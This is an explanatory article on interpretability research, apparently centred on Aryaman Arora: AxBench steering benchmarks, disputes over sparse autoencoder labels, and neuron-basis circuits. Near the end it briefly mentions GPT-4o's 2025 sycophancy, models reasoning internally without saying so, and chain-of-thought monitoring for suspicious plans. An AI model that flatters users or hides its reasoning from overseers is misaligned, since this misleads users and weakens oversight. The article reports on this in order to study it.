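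- **An SAE** has two vectors for each feature, an encoder vector e and a decoder vector d. The detection score is σ(h·e + b), where b is a learned constant and σ sets values below a threshold to zero. Steering replaces h with h + αd.
- **ReFT-r1**, which the paper introduced, trains a single direction w for both tasks. The detection score is ReLU(h·w), which is h·w if that is positive and zero otherwise.

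ReFT-r1 makes its own detection scores control the edit during training. It replaces each h with h + mw, where m is the average of the k highest detection scores in the text, and minimises

−Σ log p(yₜ | earlier tokens, edited representations) + λ Σ aᵢ

The first sum is over the tokens yₜ of the desired answer. The second is over the detection scores aᵢ outside the top k, weighted by λ. If four tokens score 4, 2, 0.5 and 0, and k is 2, then m is 3 and the penalty is 0.5λ. Training thus favours a direction that gives high scores to a few tokens and, when added, makes the answer more probable. After training, ReFT-r1 steers in the same way as DiffMean.

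### Results

The table gives averages over the four layers. The win rate is the share of concepts on which a method steers better than the SAE, with ties counted as half. Full finetuning ran only on the smaller model and on 20 concepts.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) | Win rate against SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 | 94.5% |
| LoReFT | – | 0.741 | 89.0% |
| Full finetuning | – | 0.676 | 88.8% |
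| LoRA | – | 0.615 | 82.5% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 | 81.8% |
| DiffMean | 0.942 | 0.239 | 58.7% |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.165 | 50.0% |
| SAE, feature chosen from labelled data | 0.917 | 0.157 | 48.8% |
| Linear artificial tomography | 0.712 | 0.127 | 45.8% |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 | 43.1% |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 | 43.0% |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.912 | 0.026 | 34.3% |
| Bag of words | 0.914 | – | – |

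Prompting steered best overall, but its lead came from the larger model. At layer 10 of the smaller model, prompting (0.698), LoReFT (0.701) and ReFT-r1 (0.633) scored similarly. DiffMean beat SAEs by 0.297 to 0.177 at that layer, but by 0.158 to 0.140 at layer 31 of the larger model.

Most of the other representation methods that learned from the examples steered worse than SAEs. The linear probe was among the worst at steering, although it was among the best at detecting concepts, which fits the earlier pyvene result on probes. The supervised steering vector, trained to make answers containing the concept more probable, came last. In the later RePS experiments, a vector trained with the same kind of objective scored 0.663 at layer 10 of the smaller model, compared with 0.072 for the AxBench vector. A low score on AxBench can therefore reflect how researchers trained or scaled a method as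 well as the method's limits.

The detection scores also need some caution, because vocabulary alone is enough to identify the concept in many of the synthetic texts. The bag-of-words classifier reached 0.914 by counting words, without using Gemma's internal activations. A harder version of the test, in which only about 1% of texts contained the concept, separated the methods more clearly. At layer 10 of the smaller model, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.739 for ReFT-r1, 0.529 for bag of words and 0.281 for SAEs.

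### Bad features or bad labels?

Wu and colleagues themselves attributed the SAEs' poor results partly to Neuronpedia's labels, which tend to describe particular tokens and miss more abstract concepts. When they used the training examples to pick a better feature for each concept, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering did not improve. The rise in detection suggests that many labels had pointed to the wrong feature.

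Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, offered the explanation that labels usually describe the text that activates a feature, which may have little to do with what the feature makes the model write. One feature in Gemma-2-2B responded to the word "primary", but amplifying it produced nothing useful, and eventually the model just repeated "school". Amplifying another feature, associated with "hair", made the model mention hair in a fluent sentence.

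To find features of the second kind, they project a feature's decoder vector onto the vocabulary and list the 20 tokens that score highest. They then amplify the feature while the model reads a neutral phrase, "In my experience,", and take the listed token that now ranks highest. If this token has rank r and probability p in a vocabulary of |V| tokens, they calculate (1 − r/|V|)p. The output score is the increase in this quantity over the unamplified model. Features with high output scores were mostly in later layers, and the tokens that activated them most strongly were rarely among their 20 listed tokens.

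Arad and colleagues then steered Gemma-2-9B towards AxBench's concepts and discarded features with an output score below 0.1.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as AxBench reported it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, filtered | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 on AxBench | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA on AxBench | 0.602 | 0.580 |
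| Prompting on AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |

They described this as a nearly threefold improvement, but their unfiltered scores were already well above the published ones. They had used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and sampled their own instructions. Filtering raised the score over their own baseline by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. It also removed concepts from the test, so the filtered average covers only concepts whose features steer well, while the averages for ReFT-r1 and LoRA include the difficult ones. Someone who wants to steer towards a discarded concept still has no good SAE feature for it.

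The wider point about labels has held up better. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three models and compared how easily a language model could describe their features with how well the features steered. The rank correlation was 0.298, so the more interpretable of two SAEs steered better about 65% of the time. They proposed choosing the features that most change the model's confidence in its next token. On Gemma-2-9B, this raised the steering score from 0.142 to 0.289, while choosing features by output score raised it to 0.255. They also kept whichever subset of features steered best for each SAE, so the gain may be somewhat overstated. They used AxBench's scoring on concepts from their own SAEs, and their best average, 0.399 on a Qwen model, is far below what prompting achieves on AxBench.

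### Discovery and supervision

ReFT-r1 and DiffMean are given examples of the concept they are meant to find, while SAEs are not. Supporters of SAEs value them mainly because they might reveal concepts nobody thought to look for. AxBench can't measure this ability, since each test begins with a concept that already has a name. Wu and colleagues acknowledged the difference and suggested that the two approaches could complement each other. Their own work is an example, since its list of concepts came from SAEs.

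AxBench replies that labelled examples are inexpensive. Generating them cost less than a cent per concept, so the authors could train ReFT-r1 and DiffMean directions for 16,000 concepts, about as many as a small SAE has features. They also trained a model to produce a ReFT-r1 direction from a written description alone. For concepts it had not seen, its directions scored 0.415 on steering at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, compared with 0.509 for directions trained on examples and 0.151 for SAEs. So if the user can describe a concept, not needing labels gives SAEs little advantage in steering.

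Christopher Potts, Arora's adviser and a co-author of AxBench, has questioned the claim about discovery too. An SAE has a fixed number of features, and nobody has shown that it reliably finds the most important concepts in a model. These are good reasons to doubt that an SAE gives a complete inventory, but they don't show that it fails to find useful concepts researchers didn't expect. Testing that would require a different benchmark. Potts also estimates that the computing power to train the GemmaScope SAEs would cost more than $200,000.

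### The 2026 rebuttal

The most direct challenge came in May 2026 from Jørgensen and Hansen, who called their paper a partial rebuttal. They replaced Neuronpedia's labels with tags that users had attached to posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball" in the sports forum. They measured how often each SAE feature was active in each post, then found the tag that best matched this pattern. After dropping rare tags and features with very low output scores, they kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs. At layers 17 and 32 of Gemma-2-9B, features from several forums steered about as well as LoRA had on AxBench, though prompting still did better.

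The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks because the LoRA score came from AxBench's concepts, which were probably harder than Jørgensen and Hansen's. AxBench drew its concepts at random from the SAE labels, while these 50 pairs are the ones that fitted best, and their tags name common, simple topics. Prompting also scored higher on them than on Neuronpedia's labels. Prompting is the only method that Jørgensen and Hansen compared with SAEs on the same concepts, and it scored higher than the SAEs.

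They did show that, on the concept score alone, better labels nearly closed the gap between SAE steering and prompting, which remained wide with Neuronpedia's labels. Removing the output-score filter made only a modest difference, so most of the improvement came from matching labels to features. The method did not steer Llama-3.1-8B effectively with the available SAEs.

Jørgensen and Hansen also wrote that AxBench used one steering strength for all features, whereas they chose one for each. This misreads the paper, in which Wu and colleagues state that they selected the factor "independently for every concept". They also multiplied it by the feature's maximum activation. A shared strength therefore can't explain the SAEs' low scores.

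Their doubts about the judge are better supported. One feature labelled "training" filled a drawing of a house with the word "hypertrophy", a term for muscle growth, and the judge gave it 0 for concept. A feature labelled "spain" produced a code comment in Spanish and also got 0. In a small trial, Danish undergraduates gave higher ratings than the language model on some of the scores, but the trial found no clear sign that the model favoured particular steering methods. A judge that underrates all methods equally would leave their ranking much the same, so it would have to underrate SAEs more than prompting to overturn AxBench's result.

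Arora responded on Twitter, asking, "has anyone ever written a diss track of your paper". In June 2026 Potts posted a song in reply, with one verse mocking SAEs and another mocking causal methods such as DAS because they find structure even in random networks. Potts maintained that SAEs are not competitive for this kind of steering and that no method working on a model's internals beats prompting at the basic task. Jørgensen and Hansen agree about prompting and call feature steering "controlled damage" that makes a model less useful in production. They consider it useful for testing whether a feature's label is true.

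### DeepMind's results and the work of 2026

In March 2025 the Google DeepMind team behind GemmaScope also published negative results on SAEs. Ordinary linear probes detected harmful intent in users' prompts better than classifiers built on SAE features did, especially on kinds of text that were not in the training data. The team then gave SAE research a lower priority. Neel Nanda, who led the team, still thought SAEs useful for exploring a model when researchers don't know what to look for, but no longer expected them to transform the field. These results support AxBench's findings on detection, though they have little bearing on steering. They come from a more practical task and from researchers who had good reason to hope that SAEs would succeed.

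Much research on SAE steering now combines many features. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, examined methods that use contrasting examples to rank features and then steer with the top ones. They found that some low-ranked features nearly duplicated high-ranked ones, and that including these usually helped a little. On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-2-7B, every SAE method they tested beat a plain difference-in-means vector in five of six combinations of model and task. This reverses AxBench's ranking, but here the SAE methods, like difference-in-means, learned from labelled examples. The paper, published in August, leaves prompting out of its main comparison.

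In *From Input to Output*, published in September, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built an agent that investigates a feature and describes what activates it, what it promotes and how the two are related. Of 215 features with reliable descriptions, 70.7% promoted something different from what activated them. One responded to tourism and promoted destinations such as Malibu. The team used the agent's descriptions to select features for 500 of AxBench's own concepts at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. Averaged over stricter and looser selections, this raised the score by 23.2%, from 0.140 without filtering to about 0.17. DiffMean had scored 0.178 at that layer without discarding any concepts, and prompting had scored 0.731. The agent's selection scored 30.5% higher than the output-score filter, which implies that the filter did slightly worse here than no filter. Wang and colleagues had found that the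 filter helped on the same model, so its benefit seems to depend on the SAEs and concepts.

Mueller and Belinkov, two of the researchers behind the output score, have since co-written an extension of AxBench called *MaxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), also published in September. *MaxBench* tested concepts with many possible values, such as animals or days of the week. A good representation of "animals" should make the model mention many different animals, so the researchers added a score for diversity. They looked for regions in the space of representations, drew points from each, and moved the model's representations towards those points.

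On the smallest model, Gemma-3-1B, the best of these regions scored 1.59 out of 2, while prompting scored 0.98. SAEs scored 0.99, about the same as a single DiffMean direction (1.04) and better than ReFT-r1 (0.68). ReFT-r1 was at a disadvantage because it learns a direction to add to the representation, whereas this benchmark blends the sampled point into it. On the larger models, prompting was generally best, although a curve fitted through the days of the week beat it on Gemma-3-27B, by 1.93 to 1.87. Appapogu and colleagues used another judge, an open Qwen model, and concluded that no method consistently outperforms prompting.

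## Neuron circuits at Transluce, and what Arora thinks interpretability is for

Researchers use SAE features not only for steering but also as the building blocks of circuits. A circuit is a small set of a model's components, with the connections between them, that accounts for a given behaviour. In a project at Transluce, Arora asked whether circuits need SAEs at all. Transluce studies and independently evaluates the behaviour of AI models. According to its *Research* page, it also investigates incidents involving AI agents on the public internet and trains specialised models to answer questions about other models' behaviour. Arora's recruiting page listed him as a part-time researcher there in March 2026, but the August 2026 version doesn't mention Transluce.

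### Neurons as the units of a circuit

An MLP neuron is one unit of the hidden layer in a Transformer's feed-forward block. The block expands a token's representation into a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each separately, and projects the result back to the original size. The neurons' activations are the numbers in the longer list just before that last projection. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers.

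Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give three reasons why most researchers stopped using neurons as their unit of analysis. A single neuron often fires on several unrelated inputs, a model seems to represent the same concept differently from layer to layer, and many neurons seem to help recall a single fact. Researchers instead traced circuits through SAEs and transcoders. A transcoder uses sparse features to imitate the computation of a feed-forward block.

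In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that earlier comparisons with SAE features were unfair to neurons because they used the outputs of the feed-forward block, after the projection, instead of the neurons' activations. Suppose only one neuron matters for a task. The projection multiplies its activation by a vector of 4,096 numbers, so the neuron changes nearly every number in the output. Capturing this effect may take thousands of units in a circuit made of outputs, but only one in a circuit made of activations. They hypothesize that the nonlinear function encourages features to line up with single neurons during training because it acts on each neuron separately. Nothing similar encourages features to line up with individual output numbers.

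### Testing a circuit

The main test was subject-verb agreement, on a benchmark with four kinds of sentence. In one kind, "The parents" should be followed by "are" and "The parent" by "is". In a harder kind, "The athlete that the managers" should be followed by "like" and "The athlete that the manager" by "likes". For each kind, Arora and colleagues used 300 such pairs to find a circuit and 40 others to evaluate it.

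The metric m is the model's score for the right verb minus its score for the wrong one. To see what a circuit does on its own, the researchers replace every unit outside it with that unit's average activation over the dataset. They then do the reverse, averaging out the circuit and leaving the rest alone. This gives two measures:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

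completeness = (m(rest) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

Here m(model) comes from the unaltered model and m(nothing) from a run in which every unit has its average value. Suppose these are 5 and 1. If the circuit alone scores 4.6, its faithfulness is 3.6/4, or 0.9. If the rest of the model scores 1.2, the circuit's completeness is 0.2/4, or 0.05. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0, because nothing outside the circuit should be able to do the task.

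Testing every possible set of neurons would take far too long, so the researchers give each neuron an attribution score and keep the neurons that score highest. The usual method, Integrated Gradients, moves an activation in small steps from its value on one sentence to its value on the paired one. At each step it measures the gradient, the rate at which m changes with the activation. The researchers used ten steps, each requiring its own backward pass through the model.

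RelP needs only one backward pass. Its score for a neuron v is

(v(x) − v(x′)) × ∂m/∂v

where x is the original sentence and x′ its pair. If a neuron has an activation of 2.0 on "The parents" and 0.5 on "The parent", and the gradient is 0.3, the score is 0.45. RelP computes the gradient on a simplified version of the model. It treats the attention weights, the divisor in each normalisation step and part of the nonlinear function as constants, and it halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two computed values together.

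SiLU, the nonlinear function in Llama, shows why this helps. It multiplies its input by a gate between 0 and 1. For an input of 2, the gate is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. The true gradient at that point is 1.09, and multiplying it by the input gives 2.18, which is more than the output. With the gate held constant, the gradient is 0.88, and the product equals the output. RelP therefore keeps total attribution the same from layer to layer. The simplification affects only the scores, and the researchers evaluated every circuit on the original model.

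On Llama 3.1 8B with Integrated Gradients, circuits made of activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of block outputs, though still somewhat larger than SAE circuits. RelP closed the remaining gap. About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, in a model with about 459,000 neurons at every token. Neurons also did well when the researchers supplied the original sentences without their pairs. This setup is closer to practice, since for many behaviours nobody knows what a matching pair would look like.

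Neurons matched SAEs, which makes SAEs harder to justify here because neurons need no extra training. The comparison also favored SAEs, since a circuit could include, as a single unit, everything in a representation that the SAE had failed to reconstruct. Arora and colleagues concluded that anyone proposing a new kind of learned feature should compare it with neurons.

The connections are much less sparse. To reach a faithfulness of just over 80% starting from the top 1,000 neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 connections, too many for a person to read in a diagram.

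### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues repeated a case study by Anthropic to find out whether neuron circuits make sense to a human reader. Anthropic had used a more elaborate kind of transcoder. Answering the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" takes two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The model can give the answer without writing "Texas".

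Using RelP, the researchers identified 257 neurons in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. A language model had already written a short description of each neuron, and the researchers used these to select 23 neurons by hand. They sorted them into the same six groups as Anthropic: "capital" (six neurons), "state" (six), "Dallas" (two), "Texas" (two), "say a capital" (four) and "say Austin" (three). They then multiplied the activations in each group by a factor between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer, in the expected way, for every group except "state". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named the capital of another state.

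The researchers knew Anthropic's groups when they chose the 23 neurons, which makes the match with those groups less impressive. Some neuron descriptions also fit their groups only loosely. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds mainly to words ending in "un". The steering results are better evidence, because a badly chosen group would probably not have had the predicted effect. However, these results come from one prompt and one chosen factor per group.

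In another test, the researchers varied the activation of the most important "say a capital" neuron from zero to twice its normal value on all 50 questions in the dataset. The neuron is described as responding to the phrase "is" when it refers to state capitals. In most of the questions, changing this one neuron's activation could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, as from "Austin" to "Texas". This supports the idea that the model takes the step from state to capital internally.

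The first limitation Arora and colleagues named was that a reasonably full circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret, so researchers need better ways to group neurons and describe the groups. The code was also computationally inefficient. The same four authors wrote a follow-up, *ADAG: Automatically describing attribution graphs*, to address these problems. An attribution graph is the network of neurons and weighted connections that the tracing produces. ADAG automates everything from tracing the circuit to describing it in words, which would replace the hand selection used in the Dallas example.

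A sparse circuit can also contain neurons that each have several meanings. Fereidouni and colleagues found in 2025 that SAE features are more monosemantic than neurons, meaning that each responds to fewer unrelated things. This doesn't contradict the agreement result, which concerns how many units a task needs, but it makes single neurons harder to label. Shone and Dunlap offer a partial answer for the same Llama model. They looked at what a neuron adds to the output and found that it contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron fires for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and in both cases it promotes the word "John".

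"John" doesn't appear in that neuron's automatic description. The description comes from the set that Arora and colleagues used to choose their 23 neurons. The method that produced the set favours descriptions that predict when a neuron fires, so choosing neurons by description could miss some whose role is clear only from their effects.

### Trust, science and simple things first

On his website, Arora calls understanding AI systems "both an obligation for scientists and a necessity for engineers". He also accepts the bitter lesson, Rich Sutton's observation that general methods which scale with computing power beat systems built on human knowledge. He no longer believes that people could design something better than self-supervised learning, and is now interested in how and why the learned systems work. He hopes this understanding will have practical uses. On his recruiting page, he asks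 more specifically for ways to apply interpretability throughout the training of language models to improve them.

He explained these aims at more length in an August 2026 interview with the Chinese outlet Silicon Valley 101, which 新浪网 (Sina) carried as *AI可解释性与对齐* (2026), or "AI interpretability and alignment". He said that five years earlier, people used language models for jobs such as editing text and transcribing speech, and then the models suddenly worked well enough to attract billions of dollars. He said he is most interested in what changed.

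Arora thinks solving interpretability would bring two benefits, one of which is trust. To regulate aircraft, industrial machinery and oil fracking, governments have to know how these technologies fail and who is responsible when they do. With AI, it is often unclear why something bad happened, because so much data and training contribute to any one output. He thinks even a partial understanding of why certain behaviours occur would help, for instance when a doctor or patient wants to know how a system reached its result.

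The other benefit is scientific. Experiments in AI are much easier to run than those in chemistry or biology, so the field has advanced largely through the intuitions of talented people who often can't explain why their ideas work. His example is Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the Transformer, who reported an improved kind of feed-forward block and credited its success to "divine benevolence".

When the interviewer asked why a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, isn't the best guide to how it thinks, Arora declined to say that it isn't. His main lesson from research is to try the simple thing before the complicated one. Reading the chain of thought is much simpler than solving interpretability, and he noted that AI companies already search it for suspicious plans in their safety audits, apparently with some success. AxBench followed the same rule by comparing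 SAEs with prompting, and the neuron paper recommends exhausting the use of neurons before moving on to learned features.

In the same interview, however, he said there was no doubt that models do things internally that they don't put into words. He discussed a recent Anthropic experiment in which researchers asked a model how many legs a web-spinning animal has. It answered eight without mentioning spiders, and when the researchers replaced its internal concept of a spider with that of an ant, the answer became six. Arora sees this as further evidence for a conclusion that earlier work already supported. He added that predicting text well requires this internal reasoning. He used an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, in which a model must have kept track of the evidence in a detective novel to complete the sentence that reveals the murderer at the end.

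His suggestions for automating interpretability follow the same approach. He wants to use reinforcement learning to train AI agents to investigate models, and asks what tools the agents should have. He writes that SAE features "seem to be the wrong choice", citing Anthropic's work on automated auditing. In the August version of his recruiting page, Arora also proposes a benchmark for activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another model's activations. He worries that they inherit the alignment problems of ordinary language models, and would compare them with prompting a model or asking it to confess. He expects the oracles to do poorly. If they do, the next step would be to improve them.

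He also agrees with the researcher Omar Khattab that projects matter more than papers. He argues that efficient software with good abstractions leaves researchers more time for ideas, and that other people will use it too.

### How much understanding is enough?

In an undated post quoted on the notes page *ai preds*, Arora predicts "scalable and useful LLM explainability" without further progress in understanding how the models really work. Researchers would use more computing power to search for explanations and score each one by how well it reconstructs the network's activations. An explanation would not need to recover "the truth" as long as it accounted for the behaviour in question.

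This is a practical way to produce explanations in bulk, but the score he proposes is based on how well descriptions predict activations. Descriptions that do this well can still be wrong about effects, as with the "John" neuron and many of the SAE labels in AxBench. An explanation used to settle responsibility for an accident would have to get the effects right, so it would also need to be tested by intervention, as in most of Arora's own work.

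Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, puts more weight on theory. Potts, who thanks Arora for feedback on the essay, argues that deep causal theories always lead to new techniques and products, and calls for more theoretical work. He also rejects the idea that the bitter lesson counts against interpretability, citing the way Transformers keep track of word order. Researchers studied the original scheme, found its limits and replaced it with others that let today's models handle very long texts. Enlarging the original scheme would not have been enough, and the replacements did not require building human knowledge into the model.

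Arora gives other examples of interpretability leading to better models, including the architectures Based and H3, which grew out of the discovery of induction. His experiments on associative recall support this for Based but not for H3, which failed the task.

Potts is more doubtful that interpretability helps with safety than Arora sounded in the interview. He wrote that he had no success story. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and as far as the public knows the company fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt, without using circuits or activations. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely for now on large teams trying to make it misbehave, and invest in interpretability for when such tests are no longer enough. Arora's advice to read the chain of thought first is compatible with this.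 But Potts also wants the field to diversify away from safety, while Arora named trust and regulation first among the benefits.

The most ambitious aim of interpretability is to reverse-engineer whole networks. Elhage and colleagues, in an early statement of this aim quoted in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), compared it to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. In December 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from this aim towards solving specific problems directly.

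Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire defended the ambitious approach in October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers misread the best-known evidence against interpreting individual neurons, which was a neuron in the early image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The standard explanation was superposition, which holds that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. He blames faults in the architecture for most of the hard-to-interpret neurons in the later layers. When he corrected these faults, keeping the model size and training data the same, the share of neurons in the last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%.

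Arora thinks that most neurons in language models that seem to have several meanings started with one and extended to others. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. Neurons can fire in a positive or a negative direction, and in a preliminary audit of the model Qwen3-32B he estimated that about 90% of these directions had one main function. If he is right, researchers can study networks directly, as Arora and colleagues had done with Llama, without first training an SAE.

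Potts said the essay amounted to little more than a hunch and made the underlying problems no easier, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised a report in *MIT Technology Review*. Jacob Hilton, from the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a top model's inner workings.

Goodfire followed the essay with measurements in November. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reported that neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly. When Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the parts of one model active for each token, its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same rise in loss in 23 open models and counted the neurons each one needed. In the Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9% in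 the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number per token grew about twentyfold. The limitation that Arora and colleagues put first therefore becomes more serious as models grow, because there are far more neurons to explain.
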